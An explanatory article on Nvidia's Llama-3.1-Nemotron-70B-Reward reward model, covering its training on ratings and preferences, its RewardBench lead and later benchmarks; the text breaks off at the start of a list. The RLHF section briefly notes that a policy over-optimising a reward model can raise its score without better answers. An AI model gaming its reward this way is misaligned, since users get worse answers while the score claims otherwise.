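# Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward: Nvidia's 2024 open reward model and what its RewardBench lead showed

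## What is Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and what is a reward model for?

Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward is a language model that scores the answers of other language models. The chip maker Nvidia released it on 1 October 2024. It takes an English conversation between a user and an assistant, up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and gives the assistant's last answer a single number as a score. At its release it ranked first among more than 140 models on RewardBench, a public test of such scoring models, with 94.1%.

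Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward takes most of its name from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the Meta chat model that Nvidia's researchers started from. That model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Nemotron is Nvidia's label for its own family of models. A chat model predicts the next token in a conversation, but the reward model has a small added layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into one number.

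That number means little by itself. On the model card, Nvidia warns that a higher score marks the better answer only when both answers respond to the same prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports scores from −33.5 to about 2.7 on the RewardBench answers. An answer with a score of −15 was as likely to be the good one of its pair as the bad one.

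### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers want chat models to give helpful answers, but nobody has a formula for helpfulness. Ordinary language-model training aims at something else, namely reproducing human text, and the two goals come apart. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that such training makes no distinction between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym. A human reader sees the difference at once. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgements of that kind as the training signal, and the OpenAI team's work on summaries of Reddit posts shows the three steps clearly:

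1. Collect human judgements. Labellers read two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The team released more than 64,000 such comparisons.
2. Fit a reward model. The team took a language model, added an output layer that gives one number, and trained it to predict which summary the labellers would pick.
3. Train a policy against the reward model. The policy is the language model that is to improve. It writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely.

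The third step also penalizes the policy for moving too far from its starting point, partly to keep its outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate such references.

The reward model stands in for the human readers during the third step, when the policy keeps producing new answers that nobody has judged. One score from a model like Nvidia's takes only about as much computation as generating a single token. The reward is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, though. Lambert (2025) calls it "at best a proxy objective" in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and a policy that optimises it too hard can raise its score without giving better answers.

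RLHF is now only one part of how developers train a language model after its first training on raw text. In the September 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert places it between fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. RLHF covers what no program can check, especially style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

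Reward models are also useful outside reinforcement learning, for example in filtering training data. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company used language models to write over 98% of the material for training a chat model, then scored the dialogues with an earlier reward model and discarded those below a set score. Nvidia also used that reward model to rank competing answers to a prompt. It had first prompted an ordinary chat model to compare two answers, but switched because the reward model was much better on close calls (87% against 54% on the hardest chat category of RewardBench).

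Reward models are also used for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and only the highest-scoring answer is kept. This improves the output without changing the model that writes the answers. The scores can also be used to create training data. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) generated ten answers per prompt and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring as a new pair of good and bad examples.

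Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward is better suited to best-of-N than to filtering by a fixed cut-off, because a given score does not mean the same thing for every prompt. Filtering data with it therefore requires comparing answers to the same prompt.

### Ratings and preferences

There are two common ways to ask people what they think of an answer. In a rating, an annotator looks at a single answer and gives it a score on a fixed scale. Nvidia's annotators used a scale from 0 to 4 and rated five attributes:

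- helpfulness, the overall judgement;
- correctness, meaning all the relevant facts and no errors;
- coherence, meaning consistency and clarity;
- complexity, or how much expertise it would take to write the answer;
- verbosity, or how much detail the answer goes into.

To give a preference, an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Nvidia also asked annotators to rate how much better, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better).

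Ratings and preferences each lose some information. A rating has a fixed meaning, since a 4 for helpfulness stands for a perfectly helpful answer whatever the prompt. Ratings also scale well. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) noted in *HelpSteer* that the work of rating grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of that number. Four answers to a prompt need four ratings but allow six comparisons. But a five-point scale is coarse, so two answers can both deserve a 3 even when one is plainly better. A preference records that difference but doesn't show whether either answer is good.

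Two kinds of reward model follow from this. A regression reward model learns to predict the rating of a single answer, so its scores stay roughly within the annotators' scale. Nvidia calls its version SteerLM Regression. A Bradley-Terry reward model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry for their 1952 work on paired comparisons, learns to give the preferred answer of a pair the higher score. Its training depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would make no difference. Training therefore doesn't tie the scores for one prompt to the scores for another, which is why Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, whose training ended with a Bradley-Terry stage, gives scores like −15.

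Before October 2024, Nvidia had argued for training reward models on ratings rather than preferences. People tend to favour longer answers, and its researchers worried that a model trained only on which answer won may come to treat length itself as quality. A model that has to predict verbosity as a separate attribute is more likely to keep the two apart. The argument is plausible, but nobody had tested it fairly, because no public dataset had both good ratings and good preferences for the same answers. HelpSteer2-Preference supplied one, and the new reward model came out of the resulting comparison.

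### RewardBench

Researchers used to test reward models on held-out human preference data. Annotators of the older datasets disagreed so often that accuracy levelled off somewhere between 60 and 70%, so these tests did little to distinguish the best models. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a project led from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced a test with less room for dispute. Its 2,985 prompts fall into four categories. Each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer, and where possible the chosen one is better for a definite reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected one.

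| Category | Prompts | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A thorough, correct reply to an everyday request | A clearly weaker reply |
| Chat-Hard | 456 | A reply that does what the prompt asks | A reply of nearly equal quality, or a polished one that misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal of a harmful request; for 250 harmless prompts with alarming words in them, a proper answer | Compliance with the harmful request; for the harmless prompts, a refusal |
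| Reasoning | 1,431 | A correct mathematical solution or working code | A wrong solution, or code with a bug |

Some of these comparisons are easy, but others depend on small differences. In many of the code examples, the two answers differ by only one or two tokens. The adversarial part of Chat-Hard includes rejected answers that read well but respond to a slightly different question. The Safety category tests whether a reward model favours refusals too rarely or too often, so a model that always favours them will fail on the 250 harmless prompts.

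The reward model scores both answers separately, and it gets the item right if the chosen answer has the higher score. Random scoring would be right 50% of the time. Each category has its own accuracy, with mathematics and code counting equally within Reasoning, and the overall score is the plain average of the four categories. A single Chat prompt therefore counts about four times as much as an average Reasoning prompt.

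Lambert and colleagues originally included a fifth category in the RewardBench score, Prior Sets, which consisted of test data from older preference datasets and counted at half weight. Nvidia leaves it out of its overall figures. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues treat it as optional and suspect that many competing models had trained on the matching training data. Leaving it out raises the score of ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a strong small reward model of the time, from 89.0 to 90.8. Nvidia's 94.1 and the rival scores it published alongside are all four-category averages.

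*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, uses new prompts collected from people instead of reusing prompts from existing tests. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original.

### Release, lineage and licences

The paper has eight authors, all at Nvidia: Zhilin Wang, Alexander Bukharin (an intern from Georgia Tech), Olivier Delalleau, Daniel Egert, Gerald Shen, Jiaqi Zeng, Oleksii Kuchaiev and Yi Dong. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) later presented it as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences.

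Several of the researchers had been working on the same problem for at least a year. HelpSteer, from November 2023, contained 37,120 answers, each rated by one annotator. HelpSteer2 followed in June 2024. It was smaller, with 10,681 prompts and two answers to each, but at least three people rated every answer, and the researchers discarded about half of all the annotations to keep only those that agreed reasonably well. The annotators were all based in the United States and worked in English, and the team removed prompts in other languages, which is why the new model is restricted to English. The annotators had also recorded which of the two answers they preferred, but Nvidia didn't release this data until October 2024 because, the researchers write, they had lacked the resources for experiments to show its value.

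The model's direct predecessor was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a regression reward model with 340 billion parameters that Nvidia trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings. It led RewardBench in June 2024 with a score of 92.0. Nvidia emphasized in its announcement, *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences*, that the new model beat this score at a fifth of the size.

The release, which Nvidia describes as open, includes the data, the weights and the training recipe, each on different terms. The data, both ratings and preferences, are under the Creative Commons licence CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, if they give credit. The weights (the trained parameters) are free to download, but because the model derives from Llama, users have to accept Meta's Llama 3.1 licence and acceptable use policy. For the recipe, the paper gives the training settings, the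 ranges that the team searched, and the computing time. Training a regression reward model took the equivalent of 24 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, and a Bradley-Terry model took 8 hours.

The data licence mattered commercially because several rival reward models had been trained partly on judgements by OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. Nvidia could tell businesses that its reward model did not have this problem, and its model card lists the training data as "Permissive Licensed Data Only". That label fits the reward training but does not cover Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model Nvidia started from, which the same table lists as "Not fully disclosed".

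## How was it trained on ratings and preferences together?

Nvidia's researchers trained the model first on ratings and then on preferences, and finally adjusted its weights without further training. The same annotators provided both the ratings and the preferences, judging the same answers.

### Collecting the preferences

Scale AI, an annotation company, gave each prompt and its two answers to three to five people who worked independently. Each annotator rated both answers on the five attributes, then chose between them on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues left zero off the scale to stop annotators from staying neutral and to make them look harder at small differences. Annotators could avoid choosing only by declaring both answers invalid, for instance when both gave the wrong time in Singapore. They also justified each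 choice in writing, usually in about four sentences.

They had to weigh the answers on four grounds, in this order:

1. Instruction following, including what the prompt only implies. A plan for a five-day surfing trip to Portugal has to cover five days, stay in Portugal and include plenty of surfing.
2. Correctness, which annotators could check on the internet. If a question rests on a false premise, the better answer pushes back.
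3. Formatting.
4. Clarity, with a penalty for irrelevant padding.

Annotators also had rules for rating how strongly they preferred an answer. They were to choose "slightly better" when both answers followed instructions equally well and were equally correct, and "much better" in cases such as a right answer against a wrong one. If two answers tied on everything, annotators had to prefer the shorter one. This rule works against the bias toward long answers that had made Nvidia wary of preference data.

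### Filtering out disagreement

The annotators disagreed a good deal. The researchers measured this with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and that counts a clash between −3 and 3 as far worse than one between −1 and 1. For the raw preferences it was 0.489, which they call moderate. They then filtered the data in three steps:

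1. Keep the three annotations of each task that lie closest together. From −3, −1, 2 and 3, that leaves −1, 2 and 3.
2. Drop the task if those three are more than two points apart. The task in the example has a spread of four, so it goes. This step removed 10% of the tasks, and kappa was now 0.843.
3. Average the three, round to the nearest whole number, and drop the task if the result is 0. Votes of −1, −1 and 1 average about −0.33, so that task goes too. Of the remaining tasks, 22% had a rounded average of 0, and without them kappa was 0.878.

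That left 7,118 pairs of answers, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

Some of the rise in kappa is automatic, since removing judgements that disagree raises agreement regardless of their quality. A better test is whether the filtering improved the reward model. Before the final weight adjustment, the model scored 93.7 on RewardBench. It scored 92.7 when the researchers repeated the training with the tasks with widely spread annotations left in, and 92.3 when they also used every annotation instead of the closest three. Nvidia kept the same filtering rules for its next, much larger collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

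### What the preferences added to the ratings

The preferences usually agreed with the helpfulness ratings. The correlation between the preference and the difference in the two responses' ratings was 0.90.

A second round of training was worthwhile because some preferences did not show up in the helpfulness ratings. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one answer. This can happen because each rating covers a range of quality. Wang and colleagues define a 3 as mostly helpful with "some room for improvement", which can be a little or a lot. Helpfulness ratings were equal in roughly 27% of tasks, so about one task in eight had a preference that those ratings did not capture.

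### The loss functions

A loss function measures how wrong a model's prediction is, and training adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The regression model's loss is the squared error:

loss = (predicted rating − human rating)²

If annotators rate an answer 3 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.5, the loss is 0.25. A prediction of 1 gives a loss of 4. The model can predict either all five attributes this way or helpfulness alone.

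For preferences, what matters is the gap between two scores. Write Δ for the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one, and m for the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. The researchers compared three losses:

- Regular Bradley-Terry: −log σ(Δ)
- Margin Bradley-Terry: −log σ(Δ − m)
- Scaled Bradley-Terry: −m × log σ(Δ)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, σ(Δ) is the probability that a person would choose the preferred answer. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% for a gap of 1, and 95% for a gap of 3. The Regular loss does not use m. The Margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, subtracts m from the gap. The Scaled loss, which Nvidia proposed, multiplies the whole loss by m, which has the same effect as showing the model a strong preference three times and a slight one once.

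Wang and colleagues work out what each loss comes to in a few typical cases. These are the values when annotators found one answer much better (m = 3):

| Predicted gap Δ | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right, by a lot) | 0.0486 | 0.6931 | 0.1458 |
| 1 (right, by a little) | 0.3133 | 2.1269 | 0.9399 |
| −1 (wrong, by a little) | 1.3133 | 4.0181 | 3.9399 |
| −3 (wrong, by a lot) | 3.0486 | 6.0025 | 9.1458 |

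In the row with a gap of 1, the model has ranked the right answer higher, yet the Margin loss is 2.1269. Subtracting the strength of 3 turns the gap into −2, so the loss equals the Regular loss for ranking the answers the wrong way round by two points. The Scaled loss for the same prediction is 0.9399.

The researchers argue that such a high loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from it, but that can't happen through a single pair. Training follows the slope of the loss, and for all three losses that always means widening the gap. In the worked example the slopes are also nearly equal, 0.88 for Margin and 0.81 for Scaled. They differ more at the two ends of the table. With the gap already at 3, the Margin slope is still 0.50 and the Scaled slope only 0.14; with the gap at −3, they are 1.00 and 2.86. The Margin loss therefore puts more of the training into pairs that the model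 already ranks correctly, while the Scaled loss puts more into bad mistakes. Any harm to correct predictions would have to come indirectly, through the effect of that extra training on other pairs.

The researchers see another advantage in the Scaled loss. It gives the least weight to pairs whose answers differ only slightly in quality, where annotators are more likely to pick the wrong one.

Fixed weights of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" worked for Nvidia in 2024, but they may not suit other data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call both the Margin and the Scaled loss ad hoc, because neither comes from a model of how people choose between the levels of preference. Their alternative learns from the data how large a score gap separates "slightly better" from "better", and in their experiments it did about as well as the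 older losses or better. The levels also may not mean the same thing in every dataset. On the same scale, the general-purpose preferences in HelpSteer3-Preference cluster around 2 and −2, while those in HelpSteer2-Preference cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the annotators' training or the difficulty of the prompts explains the difference.

### The recipe

The researchers started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct because it had done better in early trials than three alternatives, including Nvidia's own model with 340 billion parameters.

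Nvidia first trained a regression model on only the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, and it scored 93.0 on RewardBench. A version that predicted all five rated attributes scored 92.4. That version also needed a weighted sum to combine its predictions into one score, and training objectives for five attributes can conflict.

In the second round, the team trained this regression model further on the preferences with the Scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which raised the score to 93.7. They stopped after one pass through the 6,766 pairs, about 53 weight updates in batches of 128, because a longer run made the model overfit. The loss started lower than it would have for a chat model with a new, untrained output layer, because the regression model already gave better answers higher scores.

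The last step was ExPO, short for model extrapolation, a method from Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. It takes a model before and after a round of training and moves every weight further in the direction in which the training moved it:

new weights = trained weights + α × (trained weights − starting weights)

If training moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.12, an α of 0.5 moves it further, to 0.13. The idea is that training often stops short of the best point, so going further in the same direction may improve the model more with almost no extra computation. Here the starting weights came from the regression model and the trained weights from the Scaled Bradley-Terry model.

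Nvidia gives its extrapolation factor as 1.52, but this is probably not α, which multiplies the change in the weights before that change is added to the trained model. Zheng and colleagues tried α values from 0.1 to 0.5. Nvidia's team searched from 1.1 to 2.0, found 1.6 to be best, and then searched around it in steps of 0.01. Nvidia doesn't explain its convention, but a range that begins just above 1 makes sense if the factor is measured from the regression model, where this training started, so that 1 means the trained model unchanged. On that reading, α was 0.52, and the final model is about one and a half times as far from the regression model as the trained model is. If 1.52 were α itself, it would be about two and a half times as far.

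ExPO brought the score to 94.1:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, started from it | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same after ExPO | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Training on the preferences improved the Chat-Hard score, which fits the annotators' task of telling very good general answers from good ones. ExPO didn't improve Chat-Hard further. Its gain came from higher Safety and Reasoning scores, while the Chat score fell slightly.

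Zheng and colleagues had tested ExPO on twelve chat models, but not on reward models. It failed for pairs of models that had been trained separately. Nvidia's pair avoided that problem because one model was trained starting from the other. ExPO can also amplify unwanted behaviors along with good ones, and some models in the experiments soon began to write much longer answers. Nvidia does not report checking whether ExPO strengthened any such bias in the reward model.

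### Which parts of the recipe mattered

The dataset's first purpose was to compare ratings and preferences fairly, and the two performed almost equally well. The best regression model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from the chat model without the regression round scored 92.7. The 0.3-point gap means very little because the team also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model.

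However, the tie depended on using the strength of the preferences. The Regular loss, which ignores strength, reached only 91.5, as did the Margin loss, which uses it less effectively than the Scaled loss. If Nvidia had recorded only which answer was preferred, ratings would have looked clearly better. When training started from the regression model, only the Scaled loss improved on that model, while Regular reached 92.7 and Margin 93.0.

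Wang and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the preferences or just from a second round of training. They turned the old helpfulness ratings into preferences, treating the higher-rated answer as the winner, and ran the second round on those. The resulting model scored 92.9, no better than the regression model alone, compared with 93.7 when the second round used the annotators' direct comparisons. This is the best evidence that the direct comparisons held information that the ratings lacked, though the difference is small and rests on one reported score for each setup.

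The order of the rounds also mattered. Training on preferences first and ratings second gave a score of 92.2, lower than training on ratings alone. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch in scale. A Bradley-Terry model may give an answer −15 when annotators rated it 3, a squared error of 324, so the regression round has to begin by undoing the scale the model has just learned.

Training on the written justifications gave disappointing results. The team trained several models to compare two answers and name the better one, but none scored above 90.0. The best learned only to name the winner, while those trained on full justifications reached 88.1 at most. Comparing two answers together is harder than scoring each separately, and the researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks, with justifications in no fixed format. That caution was sensible, since Wang and colleagues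 later got better results in HelpSteer3-Preference from reward models that generate text than from models that only give a score.

### Why scores are comparable only within one prompt

The first round of training tied the model's scores to the annotators' scale from 0 to 4. The second round did not hold them to that scale, because the Scaled loss, like any Bradley-Terry loss, depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The final scores could therefore fall as low as −33.5.

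Nvidia gives an example on the card for the version of the model that works with the Hugging Face software library. When the question is what 1+1 is, the model gives "1+1=2" a score of −3.28 and "1+1=3" a score of −4.28. The correct answer scores higher, but −3.28 would make no sense for a perfect answer on the rating scale, where 0 stands for a useless one. A poor answer to some other question might well score above −3.28.

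This can cause problems for users. One of Nvidia's scripts for labelling data rounds the scores to whole numbers from 0 to 4, because its output is meant for SteerLM, an Nvidia method of training language models on rated answers. Both answers about 1+1 would come out as 0. On the original model card, Nvidia recommends using the unrounded scores to rank or filter answers. The shifting scale does no harm in reinforcement learning as long as the algorithm compares answers to the same prompt. Nvidia's version of REINFORCE does this with four answers at a time.

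## What did first place on RewardBench show?

On 1 October 2024, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward led RewardBench by 0.3 points. The runner-up was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model with 27 billion parameters from the company Skywork AI. The model card for Nvidia's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* lists their scores beside those of other rivals:

| Model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
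|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 97.5 | 85.7 | 98.1 | 95.1 | 94.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.8 | 91.4 | 96.1 | 91.9 | 93.8 |
| TextEval-Llama3.1-70B | 94.1 | 90.1 | 96.4 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 96.6 | 87.9 | 95.5 | 93.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 96.1 | 76.1 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 96.4 | 74.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 84.2 |
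| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 97.2 | 70.2 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 84.0 |

The last three are ordinary chat models acting as judges. Nvidia built its reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so the ten-point gap between the two is roughly what the reward training added. That gap is larger than any reasonable margin of error, but the gap between first and second place is much less certain.

### How much a lead of 0.3 points means

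Nvidia's model beat Skywork's by 1.7 points on Chat, 3.2 on Safety and 2.0 on Reasoning, but lost by 5.7 on Chat-Hard. That is a net gain of 1.2 points, so its average over the four categories was 0.3 points higher. If Skywork's model had got five more Chat prompts right, it would have come first.

Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores, but the category sizes that Lambert and colleagues list are enough for a rough calculation, which appears in neither paper. For an accuracy p on n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Nvidia's model has a standard error of about 0.8 points on Chat, 1.6 on Chat-Hard, 0.8 on Safety and 0.4 on Reasoning, where 447 mathematics items carry as much weight as 984 code items. For the average of the four, that gives

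√(0.8² + 1.6² + 0.8² + 0.4²) / 4 = 0.5 points.

Skywork's score also has a standard error of 0.5. The standard error of the gap between the two models would be about 0.7 if they had answered separate sets of prompts, but they answered the same prompts and probably found many of the same ones hard, which makes the comparison more precise. Even with the greatest possible overlap, where the weaker model in each category missed everything the stronger one missed, the standard error would still be almost 0.4. The lead of 0.3 is smaller than that, so the overall result is a tie.

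The differences within categories are more reliable. By the same calculation, the gaps on Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning are each at least two and a half standard errors. The models had different strengths, so their order depended on how RewardBench weighted the categories. If it had weighted every prompt equally, instead of every category, Nvidia's lead would have been about a point, because Reasoning has by far the most prompts.

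### Choosing models by their test score

The scores are uncertain both because of sampling error and because Nvidia's team used RewardBench to decide which version of a model to report. During each training run, they saved the model every ten steps. They tested the last version and the three with the lowest loss on held-out data, and reported whichever scored highest on RewardBench. They also tried three learning rates.

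The model took first place only after ExPO, a final adjustment of its weights, raised its score from 93.7 to 94.1. Skywork's model had scored 93.8. The team tried 28 extrapolation factors for ExPO before settling on 1.52, and the paper does not specify the measure they used to compare them. If they used RewardBench, then 94.1 is the best of 28 scores on the test, and a score chosen that way is usually a little inflated by luck. The 28 models were nearly identical and must have agreed on most prompts, so luck probably added only a few tenths of a point, but the lead over Skywork was only 0.3 points.

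Other developers could also tune their models to the public test. Malik and colleagues compared scores on the first and second versions of RewardBench for outside models and for models they had trained themselves without tuning to either version. The two scores agreed less closely for the outside models. The researchers see this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had fitted their models to the first version, though they don't single out any developer.

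### Overlapping prompts

After Nvidia submitted its paper, the maintainer of RewardBench told the team that 42 prompts in HelpSteer2-Preference overlapped with prompts in RewardBench. Two prompts counted as overlapping if they shared any run of seven words. This rule catches nearly every real duplicate, but it also catches prompts that share only an opening template, such as "I want you to act as a novelist". Wang and colleagues suspect that both collections drew on shared ChatGPT conversations.

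The team removed the 42 prompts and repeated the training up to the step before ExPO. The new model scored 93.3, compared with 93.7 for the original at that stage. Wang and colleagues conclude that the overlap hardly mattered, and they are probably right. The answers in the two collections came from different models, so the reward model could not have memorised which answer should win. The largest drop was in Reasoning, from 96.7 to 96.1. RewardBench takes the mathematics and programming problems in that category from existing test sets. Those problems are unlikely to have come from shared chats, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain much of the difference.

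Nvidia doesn't report a score for the retrained model after ExPO. If ExPO had added the same 0.4 points again, the model would have scored 93.7 and placed second.

### Who labelled the Chat-Hard prompts

Nvidia had an explanation for its one clear defeat. Chat-Hard combines six smaller sets of prompts. In three of them, people decided which answer was better, and in the other three GPT-4 did. Multiplying the published accuracies by the sizes of these sets gives the number of prompts that each model got right:

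| Set | Judge | Prompts | Nvidia correct | Skywork correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Natural | People | 100 | 95 | 96 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | People | 134 | 119 | 120 |
| LLMBar Manual | People | 46 | 35 | 36 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 92 | 80 | 90 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 47 | 34 | 43 |
| MT-Bench Hard | GPT-4 | 37 | 28 | 32 |

Skywork's model was ahead by one prompt in each set that people had labelled. GPT-4 had labelled 23 of the 26 prompts that separated the two models, and Nvidia's model trailed by 10.8 to 19.2 percentage points in the sets with GPT-4 labels. Skywork's training data included OffsetBias, a dataset with judgements by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that Skywork's model had learned to predict GPT-4's preferences rather than people's. Without the GPT-4 sets, Nvidia's overall lead would have been about 1.5 points.

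The sets differ in more than their labels. GPT-4 also helped make the wrong answers in two of them, supplying similar prompts for GPTInst and unhelpful answers for GPTOut. OffsetBias was meant to make automatic judges less biased, and Skywork's model may have learned from it to recognize this kind of polished but useless answer, which would be a real skill. RewardBench can't separate the two explanations because no set has the same answers labeled by both people and GPT-4.

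### What the Safety score covers

Of the 740 Safety prompts, 490 call for a refusal: 100 requests for dangerous content, 100 for offensive content, and the rest from two older collections of prompts that a model should decline. A reward model that always favoured refusals would score 66%, so Nvidia's model, which scored 95.1%, could usually tell the prompts it should refuse from the 250 harmless ones.

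The model's preference for refusing harmful requests probably came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, since HelpSteer2 had no examples that taught it. Nvidia had excluded harmful content, illegal activities, profanity and stereotyping from both the prompts and the answers, so its annotators never compared a refusal with a harmful reply. The reward training then shifted this preference unintentionally. Regression and Bradley-Terry models that Nvidia trained on this harmless data scored from 90.5 to 95.1 on Safety, depending on the loss function and the number of training steps.

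The test is also narrow. Each item is a single request with one answer that complies and one that refuses, and none of the four categories includes multi-turn conversations. The score of 95.1 is good evidence that the model won't reward a policy for obeying plainly harmful requests, but much weaker evidence about harms that refusing wouldn't address, such as a dangerous mistake in medical advice.

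### The model on later tests

Several harder tests appeared between October 2024 and mid-2025. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, ran Nvidia's model on six of them as well as on RewardBench. They work at Skywork AI and were presenting a new series of reward models, so they had an interest in the outcome. The table shows Nvidia's model beside the runner-up of October 2024 and one of Skywork's small new models, which has 1.7 billion parameters:

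| Test | What the reward model has to do | Nvidia 70B | Skywork 27B (2024) | Skywork 1.7B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Choose the better of two answers | 93.9 | 93.8 | 90.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly, find the one good answer among four | 76.7 | 75.8 | 68.3 |
| PPE Preference | Predict the choices of people using Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chat models | 64.2 | 60.3 | 67.6 |
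| PPE Correctness | Pick out answers that are verifiably correct | 63.2 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| RMB | Judge helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 kinds of task | 64.9 | 69.5 | 78.1 |
| RM-Bench | Notice small errors despite differences in style | 72.2 | 68.5 | 78.7 |
| JudgeBench | Tell correct from incorrect answers to hard questions | 65.8 | 65.2 | 72.9 |
| Average | | 71.6 | 70.5 | 75.2 |

Nvidia's model scored higher than Skywork's 2024 model on five of the six newer tests, so it may have had a small real advantage despite their tie in October 2024. Skywork's model scored 4.6 points higher on the sixth, RMB, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings, with people checking the quality of the data. On PPE Preference, where the labels are people's own choices, Nvidia's model scored 3.9 points higher. This is what one would expect if Skywork's model had learned GPT-4's preferences, as suggested in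 the Chat-Hard dispute, although the two tests differ in many other ways.

Skywork's small model has about a fortieth as many parameters as Nvidia's and scored 3.6 points lower on RewardBench, yet it did better on five of the seven tests and had the higher average. Anyone choosing between the two by RewardBench alone would have picked the model that was weaker on most of the other tests. Skywork trained its model on 26 million preference pairs from public datasets, checked by people and language models, while Nvidia used 6,766 pairs.

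Skywork chose and ran the tests, but its figures for Nvidia's model look fair. Nvidia's team later measured 70.7 on RM-Bench, slightly below Skywork's figure, and 66.9 on JudgeBench, slightly above it. The choice of set-up matters more for close comparisons. On RM-Bench, Nvidia's model leads Skywork's 2024 model by 3.7 points in Skywork's measurements but only 0.2 in Nvidia's. On JudgeBench, the lead is 0.6 points in Skywork's measurements and 2.6 in Nvidia's. The RewardBench 2 score of 76.7 comes from Skywork alone. Malik and colleagues leave Nvidia's model out of their table of top performers, although that score would have been high enough to include it.

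Liu and colleagues found the same problem across 31 leading open reward models. Over the whole range of scores, models that did better on RewardBench also tended to do better on other tests, but between about 80 and the mid-90s a higher score didn't reliably mean a better model. In an extreme case, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4 on RewardBench, above Nvidia's model, but only 52.3 on PPE Preference, where guessing would give 50.

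### Style and substance

RM-Bench also shows where Nvidia's model was weak. Each test item pairs a correct answer with one that contains an error, sometimes only a single changed word, and the benchmark varies the answers' length and formatting. In the easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or has more formatting, such as headings and bold type. In the normal ones, the two answers match in style, and in the hard ones, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

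Nvidia's model got 92.2% of the easy comparisons right, 76.5% of the normal ones and 47.8% of the hard ones, the last slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. When the incorrect answer had the more appealing style, the model preferred it about half the time.

Nvidia's older reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had a lower average on RM-Bench (69.5), but its accuracy fell less between the easy comparisons (81.0%) and the hard ones (56.1%). Nvidia had trained that model only on ratings, expecting this to curb the bias towards long answers. These results fit that expectation but don't prove it, because the two models also differ in size and base model.

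### Why Nvidia stopped using RewardBench

In May 2025, seven months after Nvidia had advertised its first place, its researchers declared RewardBench "no longer relevant" for comparing top reward models. Wang and colleagues give three reasons in HelpSteer3-Preference:

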